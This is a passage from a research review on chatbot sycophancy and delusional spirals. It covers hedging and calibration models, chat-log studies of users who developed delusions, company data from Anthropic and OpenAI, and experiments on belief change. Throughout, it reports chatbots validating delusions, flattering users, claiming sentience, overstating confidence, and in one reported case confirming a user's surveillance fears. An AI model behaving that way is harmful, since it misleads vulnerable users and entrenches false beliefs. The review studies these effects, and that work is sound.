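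Memory features might carry a position into a new conversation, where a user could otherwise get a fresh opinion, but the evidence is limited. For *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) created 2,400 sequences of 10 to 50 conversations in which a user's opinions stay the same, change with evidence or come under pressure to drift. They tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without a system for retrieving past conversations. Models that personalized their replies heavily were poor at resisting drift, while more factual models missed genuine changes of mind. Myakala and colleagues point out that a retrieved statement doesn't show whether the user still believes it. A chatbot with memory could therefore bring back a delusion that the user had abandoned.

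Memory may also help explain a gap in Moore and colleagues' results. When they reran GPT-4o, it gave delusional replies in 50.3% of cases, compared with 86.2% in the original chats, which were mostly with the same model. The original chats may have drawn on memories and hidden instructions that the test didn't include. However, the researchers had selected excerpts with harmful replies, so the rate would probably have been lower on a rerun anyway.

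### Which interventions helped?

Aquilina and colleagues tried seven changes to how the four open models prepared their replies, comparing each with a minimal prompt. Having the model assess the user's distress first cut the odds of enabling harm by 64% when the user had no delusion, but by only about 3% when the user was delusional. A general safety prompt slightly reduced validation of delusions, but the difference could be due to chance. Summarizing the conversation first seemed to make the replies worse, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusional content.

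Only one method significantly reduced validation of delusions. It had the model first assess whether the user was delusional and then write a recommendation for how to reply. This depends on recognizing delusions, which some models did badly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not delusional.

Shimgekar and colleagues instead gave the chatbot the delusion score of the user's latest message. With GPT-5, the simulated users' scores then fell by an average of 0.019 per turn instead of rising by 0.021, and the smaller models showed similar reversals. The change may have come from the mention of a delusion score, which signals to the chatbot that delusions are a concern, rather than from the score's value. Giving the chatbot the same score every time would help separate the two explanations. A simulated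 user who follows the chatbot to a neutral topic will also score lower, even if a real person would have kept the belief. And a real user who dislikes the more cautious replies can switch to a more agreeable chatbot, which the simulated users could not do.

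## Does it matter how the chatbot expresses uncertainty?

"This proves your theory" and "one small study hints that you may be right" both agree with the user, but they shouldn't strengthen his belief equally. Chandra and colleagues give every reply the same weight, however the chatbot words it. We can add wording to the model by letting the chatbot's expressed confidence set the likelihood ratio the user assigns to a reply. The precision each party reports has the same role in Qiu and colleagues' equations.

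### Which replies does the chatbot hedge?

The following calculations use Chandra and colleagues' settings but are not their own. Let h be the weight that the user gives to a reply chosen to please him, as a fraction of the usual weight on the log-odds scale. If h is 0.5, one such reply takes an undecided user from 50% to 55% instead of 60%. With p as his belief in the falsehood, his average movement toward it in each round is:

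(1 − π) × (0.4 − 0.6) + π × h × (2p − 1)

The first part comes from impartial replies and the second from flattery. Setting the total to zero gives:

tipping belief = 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − π) ÷ (π × h)

When π is 0.5, the tipping belief is 60% without hedging and 70% if the chatbot's hedges halve the weight of its flattery. There is no tipping belief when h is below 0.2.

The result is different if the chatbot hedges every reply, including the impartial ones. The factor h then multiplies both parts of the sum and cancels out, so the tipping belief stays at 60%. The user still moves toward whichever answer he was heading for, but more slowly. The table gives an undecided user's chance of ever exceeding 99% confidence in the falsehood when π is 0.5.

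| What the chatbot hedges | Tipping belief | Chance of passing 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 31% |
| Every reply, to half weight | 60% | 25% |
| Only flattering replies, to half weight | 70% | 18% |
| Only flattering replies, to zero weight | None | 0.8% |

Hedging every reply still helps a little, because each reply then changes the user's belief less, and a short run of misleading replies is less likely to carry the user past the tipping belief. But the user also learns the truth more slowly. Hedging helps most when the chatbot hedges more on weaker evidence. A result that the chatbot invents to please the user is not evidence, so the user should give it no weight. A chatbot that always conveyed this would be as safe as an impartial one.

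A chatbot that can recognize its own flattery could stop flattering, but it may be easier to train a chatbot to judge how well the evidence supports a claim than to train it to disagree with people. That judgment would also help when the chatbot is wrong for reasons other than flattery.

### A chatbot that matches the user's confidence

A chatbot could also take its tone from the user, sounding tentative when he is tentative and certain when he is certain. Suppose the weight of a flattering reply equals the user's confidence in the view he has just voiced. An undecided user then gives flattery only half weight, as in the third row of the table. But when he voices the falsehood, which happens with probability p, the reply has weight p, and when he voices the truth it has weight 1 − p. The average push from flattery is:

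π × [p² − (1 − p)²] = π × (2p − 1)

This is the same push as from a chatbot that never hedges, so the tipping belief falls back to 60%. The chatbot hedges when the user is undecided, but its hedges disappear as he becomes convinced. If the user weights flattery by twice his confidence, so that it gets its ordinary weight when he is undecided and double when he is convinced, the tipping belief is 55%.

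*Pander Score* (2026) proposes a measure of this mirroring. For each claim, judges estimate how much belief a user's question implies and how much the reply expresses. The score is the slope that relates the two. A slope near zero means that the chatbot expresses about the same confidence regardless of the belief implied by the question.

The little evidence on how models respond to a confident user doesn't fit the idea that they simply mirror the user's confidence. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images, then pressed each model to accept wrong answers to the questions it had answered correctly. Simply stating the wrong answer worked in 58% of cases on average, but stressing certainty worked in only about 24%. Emphatic certainty may signal to a model that someone is testing it. However, the study measured whether models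 changed their answers, so it would not detect a model that kept its answer but expressed it more confidently.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A chatbot is calibrated if the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers usually test this by asking the chatbot to state its confidence as a number. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was badly overconfident, while Fable 5 was close to calibrated, or mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked newer models to name the author of a text.

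| Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answering questions | 98% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | 14% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming an author | 15% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Naming an author | 22% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | 43% | 5% |

A user who starts undecided on a yes-or-no question and takes the model's 98% confidence at face value will put the odds that its answer is right at 49 to 1, but an accuracy of 82% justifies less than 5 to 1. On the log-odds scale, he gives the reply about 2.6 times the weight it should get.

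Calibration depends on the task as well as the model. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell photographs of people from AI-generated portraits, its mean confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most models from a month earlier were overconfident in the same test, by up to 29 points. But newer models aren't always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was much worse calibrated than any other model, including models of the previous generation.

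The conjectures are the task most like Brooks's conversation, because he was also asking about mathematics that nobody had worked out. Part of the gap there arises because a model that picks the problems it rates most promising will tend to pick those it overrates most. A user who asks a chatbot which of his ideas is most promising makes a similar selection.

### Do the words carry the same information?

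In ordinary conversation, chatbots rarely give percentages. They write "probably" or "I think", or don't hedge at all. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such phrases have a stable meaning in the output of 13 models. They asked a model the same question repeatedly and measured its internal confidence in a statement as the share of its other answers that did not contradict the statement. For each phrase, they then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it.

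On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average confidence for a phrase differed from its confidence in a new sentence with that phrase by 0.11 when both came from the same kind of task, and by 0.26 when they came from different tasks. The averages also differed little between phrases. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though one small model showed no drop. A user can therefore learn more from whether a chatbot hedges than from which hedge it uses.

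Training on human ratings probably discourages hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the ratings that companies use for this training and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. Models at the time seldom hedged even when they were wrong, and when they were told to express their confidence, 47% of the answers they called confident were wrong. Sycophancy may add to the problem. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model trained to be sycophantic needed the largest correction to its confidence scores, and that some of the error remained afterward.

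Models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models the same answers, placed in the user's message or in the model's earlier reply, and asked them to rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high". Ratings averaged 27 points higher out of 100 when the answer appeared in the model's reply. The gap ranged from 3 points for the largest Llama model to 46 for the larger Qwen model. If this carries over to long conversations, a chatbot would express more confidence in a user's idea just because it had restated it.

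### Does confidence shift under pressure?

At least in small open models, stated confidence becomes less informative after a user pushes back. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and followed each answer with a persuasive challenge. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 22 to 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44 to 58 for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 26 to 31 for Gemma 2 9B. Many answers changed from right to wrong, and the models' confidence did not fall to match.

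In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that the stated confidence of Qwen2.5 7B fell as the user kept talking, whether the user repeated the question or supplied the right answer. On the same turns, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer often rose. A researcher who studies how a user and a chatbot update each other's beliefs therefore has to measure the confidence the user can read, because the model's internal scores may move in the opposite direction.

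Two other results are also evidence against an automatic rise in confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a language model changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify when advice opposed its answer, but only 1.1 times as much when advice supported it. A supportive user would therefore raise such a model's confidence by about the right amount if his opinion were independent evidence. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models questions and followed each question with four neutral requests, such as to elaborate. On open-ended questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. The confidence of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed over the full set of questions. Each model answered only 15 questions, so the study could easily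 have missed small drifts.

All these tests use questions with established answers, short conversations, or both, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that has spent days developing a theory with an increasingly excited user.

### How do people read a chatbot's confidence?

People do respond to hedges. The clearest evidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 301 people saw answers from three older models, 40 questions each, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people usually overestimated the accuracy. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, rating the correct answer in a pair higher about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct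 answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out information about reliability that was available in the models.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers rose with each level of stated certainty. It also rose with length, from a bare answer to a short explanation to a long one, although the longer explanations made people no better at spotting errors. A chatbot that hedges in its first sentence and then writes four enthusiastic paragraphs may therefore undo much of the hedge's effect. The experiment didn't vary how fluent the answers were.

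When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the hedge happened to match the language model's internal probability, people judged the answers more accurately. Their own choices did not improve, because most knew too little about the subject to find a better answer. In the coupled model, this means that wording affects people's h, and a chatbot could use this to benefit its users.

Hedges can also have unintended effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often overall, perhaps because they took the unmarked words as verified. Showing a single uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Showing uncertainty about relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches.

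In everyday use, a chatbot's hedges seem to prompt little checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim and the user replied. After a chatbot reply that expressed uncertainty, the odds that the user asked for support rather than carrying on were 1.10 times as high as after other replies, and the odds that the user disputed the claim were 1.04 times as high. These are associations, and chatbots may hedge more on subjects that people would question anyway. Chatbots referred to research, experts or other authorities in about 32% of these replies and gave a web address in 1.3%. A phrase such as "studies show" may make a reply more persuasive without giving the user anything to check.

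*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the confidence an AI displayed, and stayed there when they later worked alone. The effect was weaker when they learned immediately whether each decision was right.

People also learn how much to trust a chatbot from this kind of feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot told to argue for a particular answer. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed a reliable chatbot 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Someone who believes that he has overturned physics, or that an agency is watching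 him, rarely gets to check his belief against a correct answer.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied how a chatbot expresses uncertainty over many turns and measured the user's belief along the way. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording but showed each answer once. Jones and colleagues used repeated conversations but varied the chatbot's accuracy. Batista and Griffiths came close. They measured how people's confidence changed while they tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, but the study varied the evidence rather than the wording, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

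An experiment could use the 60:40 version of the beads task. In each round, the participant says which jar he favors and how sure he is, and the chatbot reports a bead. Half of its reports are impartial and half are chosen to agree with the participant. The chatbot hedges none of its reports to the first group, all of its reports to the second, and only the reports chosen to agree with the participant to the third. For the fourth group, it matches the participant's confidence. Comparing how far participants' beliefs move after hedged and unhedged reports of the same bead would give a direct estimate of h.

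The groups should differ most among people who begin about 65% sure of the wrong jar, for example because of a misleading hint. If hedges halve the weight of a report, the tipping belief is 60% in three groups, so these people should on average become more certain of the wrong jar. In the group with selective hedging, the tipping belief is 70%, so they should on average drift back toward the right jar. The expected drift is only about 0.02 in log-odds per round at the start, compared with 0.41 for a single unhedged report, so the experiment would need dozens of rounds and probably hundreds of participants.

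## Do real chat logs show influence in both directions?

In chat logs from 19 people who developed delusions, the user's delusional messages help predict the chatbot's, and vice versa. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would several other processes. The evidence comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which a team led by Ashish Mehta of Stanford University published in April 2026 and revised in October.

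### The logs and their labels

The 390,447 messages came from members of the Human Line Project and from people whom journalists referred to the researchers. Ten participants mostly used GPT-4o and one used GPT-5. The model was unknown for the other eight.

A language model labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, using the three preceding messages as context. It was told to count only impossible or extremely implausible ideas that the speaker seemed to mean. A majority of three human raters also judged 75% of the chatbot messages it labeled delusional to be so, and the model identified 82% of the chatbot messages that the majority judged delusional. For user messages, the figures were 67% and 80%. The raters agreed with one another only moderately (0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By the model's labels, 15.3% of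 user messages and 28.6% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, describe the content of an overlapping set of logs. About half of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half had long discussions of AI sentience. Six developed rituals, some meant to preserve "their" chatbot across sessions. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

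More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Moore and colleagues often saw the chatbot rephrase what the user had said, extend the idea, and then tell him it had great implications. This resembles the user who counts his own words as evidence when the chatbot repeats them, except that here the chatbot also adds to them.

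### How the statistical model works

Mehta and colleagues treat each delusional message as an impulse that affects later messages and then fades. For each of the four pathways of influence, the model keeps a running total of hidden influence and updates it whenever the party being influenced takes a turn:

new influence = e^(−λ) × (old influence + number of new delusional messages)

The decay rate, λ, differs between pathways. Dividing 0.693 by it gives the half-life, the number of turns in which half the influence disappears. The model then adds the influences on the log-odds scale:

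log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + strength × influence from the other party + strength × influence from one's own earlier messages

Baselines and strengths vary from person to person, but decay rates are the same for everyone. All influence resets to zero when a new conversation begins.

The table shows how much one delusional message adds to the log-odds of the next three messages from the party it influences. The self-influence strengths come from the April version.

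| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| User to himself | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The published strengths make the two parties look more unequal than they are. Influence decays once before it takes effect, so the published strength of 5.68 never applies in full. A delusional message from the user adds 1.25 to the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply is delusional, a little over twice the effect of a delusional chatbot message on the user's next message. By the third turn, the chatbot's influence is larger than the user's.

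Suppose a chatbot's baseline chance of giving a delusional reply is 7%, the average in the April version. After a user sends one delusional message, the chance that the next reply is delusional rises to 21%. If that reply is harmless, the chance falls to 9% for the second reply and nearly returns to baseline by the third. But if the first reply is delusional, the chatbot's influence on itself keeps the chance for the second at 21%. Even if the second reply is harmless, the chance for the third is still 14%.

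### What the fit shows

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot affects the user by removing that pathway from the model and fitting it again. The fit worsened, with a test statistic of about 3,008 in the April version, far above the 8 or so needed for significance at the usual 5% level. But with some 181,000 user messages, even a small effect is highly significant. Including the pathway raises the probability the model gives to each label by less than 1% on average.

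The chatbot's influence on its own later messages accumulated the most. In the April version, it added an average of 1.08 to the log-odds of a delusional reply, while each of the other pathways added between 0.25 and 0.39. At about a quarter of all points in the logs, the chatbot's earlier messages multiplied the odds of another delusional one by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the user pushes it. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover from its own bad reply, since most tests check only how it responds to a delusional user.

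The user's influence on the chatbot is the least certain of the four influences. The April version estimated its strength at 2.57, with an uncertainty range of −3.16 to 8.31, so the data were compatible with no average influence. The influence also varied greatly between participants. The revision more than doubled this estimate but barely changed the estimate of the chatbot's influence on the user.

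### Could something else explain the pattern?

The test is a version of Granger causality. Series A "Granger-causes" series B if the pasts of A and B together predict B better than B's past alone. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms, although it doesn't cause them. Mehta and colleagues say that their estimates are not definitive evidence of cause, and that an experiment designed to produce delusions would be unethical.

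One alternative explanation is that conversations differ in subject. Suppose a man asks for recipes in half of his chats and discusses his theory of physics in the other half. None of the messages about recipes are delusional, but 60% of those about physics are. Across all his chats, the chance of a delusional message is 30%. Once one has appeared, the chat must be about physics, so the chance for the next message is 60% even if neither party influences the other. The model has a baseline for each person but not for each conversation, so it would attribute this difference to influence. This would inflate all four pathways, including the apparently strong effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Adding a baseline for each conversation would show how much of the influence remains.

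Labeling errors could also create the appearance of influence. The labeling model missed about one in five of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If the chatbot repeated the delusion in such a message, its reply would help predict the user's next message because it reflected a belief that the label had missed. The chatbot would then seem to influence the user even if it had only repeated him.

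The context used for labeling raises a similar problem. When a user writes "Yes, exactly", the labeling model has to read the chatbot's previous message to decide whether he is endorsing a delusion. Using this context is often correct, because agreeing with a delusion is a way to endorse it. But if the surrounding text also biases the model's labels in doubtful cases, neighboring labels will match too often. The model sees three messages of context, including the other party's last two. By the revised estimates, those two turns account for about 95% of the user's total influence on the chatbot and 82% of the chatbot's on the user.

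The labeling instructions address this in part. Moore and colleagues told the model to judge the target message itself, quote the words that supported its decision, and use earlier messages only to settle an unclear meaning. A stricter check would be to label a sample of messages without context and see whether the estimated influence shrinks.

The sample also limits what we can conclude. The participants came forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Without ordinary conversations for comparison, the study can't show whether influence is stronger in a spiral than in any other long chat. In the logs that Moore and colleagues describe, one person contributed 31% of the messages and two people contributed almost half. Where the model was known, 81% of the messages were from chats with GPT-4o, which many newer models don't resemble.

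Of the four pathways, the chatbot's influence on itself has the best support from outside these logs. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a concerning reply in simulated conversations, the chatbot's later replies improved. These logs provide no comparable experimental evidence that the chatbot influences a real user. The comparison between models makes it less plausible that users' delusions developed independently of the replies, but it doesn't rule that out.

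### Does the loop sustain itself?

Mehta and colleagues do not say whether the influence they measured is strong enough to sustain itself. We can check this roughly with their equations by replacing each message with the average chance that it is delusional. The following figures use the revised estimates for influence between the user and the chatbot and the April estimates for everything else.

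For the average participant, the loop is below that point. Over a long conversation, about 12% of the chatbot's messages and 7% of the user's would be delusional, compared with 7% and 5% if no message influenced any other. A burst of delusional messages would fade, though slowly. If both parties had been writing only delusional messages, the delusional share of the user's messages would fall below half after about seven turns, and the chatbot's would take more than 20.

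By contrast, if a pair's baselines are both one standard deviation above average, about 97% of the chatbot's messages and 84% of the user's would end up delusional in a long conversation. The baselines are only about 14% for the chatbot and 15% for the user, but each delusional message now makes others likely enough that the total keeps growing. April's lower estimate of the user's influence on the chatbot leads to the same conclusion for both pairs.

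If we remove the chatbot's influence on this second user, his share of delusional messages settles at 29% instead of 84%. The chatbot's share stays at about 91% because its own earlier replies continue to influence it. In this model, a runaway therefore depends on both the user and the chatbot being somewhat inclined toward delusional messages from the start, and the user's high share depends heavily on the chatbot's influence.

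If differences between conversations have inflated the estimates of influence, fewer pairs would be above this threshold. The model also resets all influence at the start of each chat, although users keep their beliefs between chats, so the reset may cause it to understate how long a delusion lasts. It also counts delusional messages instead of measuring conviction, and a user who is completely certain that he has overturned physics may still send messages about other subjects.

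### What accompanies longer conversations?

The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Moore and colleagues tested which kinds of message tend to come before a long continuation, adjusting for the message's position in the conversation. After either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient and after statements that gave the user or his ideas grand significance.

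Talk of romance and talk of sentience tended to occur together. A user who is in love with a chatbot has a motive to believe that it can love him back. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

These are correlations, and a person who is already attached to a chatbot will both write affectionate messages and stay longer. Still, they suggest that what is said in a conversation may affect how long it lasts. Models of evidence leave this out because they treat the number of rounds as fixed or unlimited, whereas a real user decides after every reply whether to continue. If the replies that support a delusion also keep him talking, he will receive more of them than the chatbot's agreement rate alone would imply.

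### What the companies' data add

AI companies can examine far more conversations than outside researchers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "reality distortion potential", meaning the potential to give the user false beliefs. Severe cases, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

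The most common cause of the distortion was sycophantic validation, and fabrication was less common. Sharma and colleagues sorted the conversations into groups, and in most groups the distortion grew as the chat went on, with users typically seeking validation and then building on it. In one group, users who suspected surveillance asked questions such as "am I crazy?", and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. This looks like influence in both directions, but the researchers did not estimate how strongly either party affected the other.

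Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training on such ratings would create a second, slower loop between users and successive versions of the chatbot.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also gives the 0.07% figure for weekly users, estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges that rates this low are hard to measure. If a detector wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, those errors alone would produce the 0.01% figure. The figure also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts messages that suggest an illness, while Anthropic counts conversations in which the chatbot may mislead someone.

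Chatbot companies could test the chatbot's influence on users much better than anyone else, because they change the chatbot for millions of people at once. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 in 2025 cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If the chatbot's replies sustain delusions, signs of delusion in users' messages should have declined after the update, especially among people who already showed them. The published figures cover the change in replies but don't compare users' messages before and after. OpenAI has since worked on recognizing risks that emerge only over many messages, but has so far focused on self-harm and harm to others.

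## Do experiments on people show the predicted changes in belief?

Researchers can test how a chatbot's agreeableness affects users' beliefs by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable chatbots, which chat logs alone can't show. The models predict that people who talk to an agreeable chatbot will become more certain without becoming more accurate, and that this effect will grow with each round. Several experiments find more certainty when researchers tell the chatbot to agree. The results for ordinary chatbots conflict, and there is little evidence on whether the effect grows over a conversation.

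### Finding a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their proof about sycophantic evidence by adapting a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The participant sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. People usually guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and then look for examples that fit their guess. In the adapted version, the rule was that all three numbers are even.

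The 557 participants each played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw three numbers, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the other two. Four of the five groups differed in how the chatbot chose those two sequences.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
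|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked (the unmodified chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, yet became slightly more confident, which is the pattern the models predict.

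Some of the other comparisons are weaker. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between participants shown examples that fit their rule and those shown examples that contradicted it. The unmodified chatbot did not differ significantly from the one told to confirm in discovery or confidence, and Batista and Griffiths conclude that the two behave alike. But their equivalence test for discovery allowed a gap of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the unmodified chatbot's discovery rate, so it supports only a rough match.

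In the fifth group, the chatbot praised the participant's thinking but had no instructions about examples. 11.8% of this group found the rule, so praise did not seem to lower the success rate below that of the unmodified chatbot. The choice of examples probably mattered more than praise.

Most of the difference in confidence arose because people who saw random examples lost confidence, rather than because the agreeable chatbots raised it. Part of that loss may have occurred because participants rated whatever rule they stated in that round, so someone whose first idea had just failed was rating a new guess. About 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming examples, but these missing ratings are too few to explain a gap of 66 points.

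The participants also reacted far less than a naive Bayesian would. If the numbers run up to 100, there are 125,000 sequences of three even numbers, but only 48 in which they go up by two. Each of those 48 is therefore about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true one, so a user who took the chatbot's example for a random draw should be almost certain of the narrow rule after seeing it. Confidence rose by less than 10 points on average. It had limited room to rise, since people must have started at 57 or higher on average to lose 56.8 points, but many probably also suspected that the chatbot had picked its examples to fit.

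### Political opinions and personal quarrels

People's existing beliefs also shift, but only slightly. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes their design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, questioned another group's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

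*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The chatbot without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking to the agreeable one than after talking to the disagreeable one. This difference did not appear when the chatbots only validated or only disagreed, without supplying facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. These results fit the simulations of the factual sycophant. People also rated the agreeable chatbots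 as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, much as a naive user would.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found larger effects on how right people think they are in a quarrel. In two of their experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read one reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves 2.04 and 1.53 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who read the criticism. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those whose chatbot endorsed their behavior rated themselves 1.04 points, or 25%, more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or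 make amends.

The first two experiments come close to showing that people can become more certain without becoming more accurate, if one accepts the Reddit verdict as the truth. But all three experiments compare endorsement with criticism, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from endorsement making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

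Their second experiment also varied whether people believed the reply came from an AI or a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but it influenced them just as much. Those who considered the adviser more objective were influenced more, as the models would predict if such people discount flattery less.

### Advice that moderated people's choices

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much tax someone owes, or how to invest a sum of money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after discussing the decision with a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. The chatbot was GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, instructed either to imitate an ordinary consumer product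 or to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning. A naive user who counted each consideration equally would move further in that direction. Instead, chatting with it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version, in which 77% of considerations favored the user's leaning, left the gap about the same.

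People also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller and their certainty rose by 0.14. On matters of preference, certainty rose by 0.12, though there is no way to tell whether that increase was justified. The measure closest to the belief in a spiral model, people's confidence that the best choice lay on the side they had first favored, did not change significantly.

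Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chats would push people further apart. The two economists write of fears about sycophantic AI that "our evidence should assuage such worries". Their evidence does assuage them for brief advice on unfamiliar decisions. But the experiment also supports part of the theory, because making the chatbot more sycophantic removed the moderating effect.

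### Why do the results differ?

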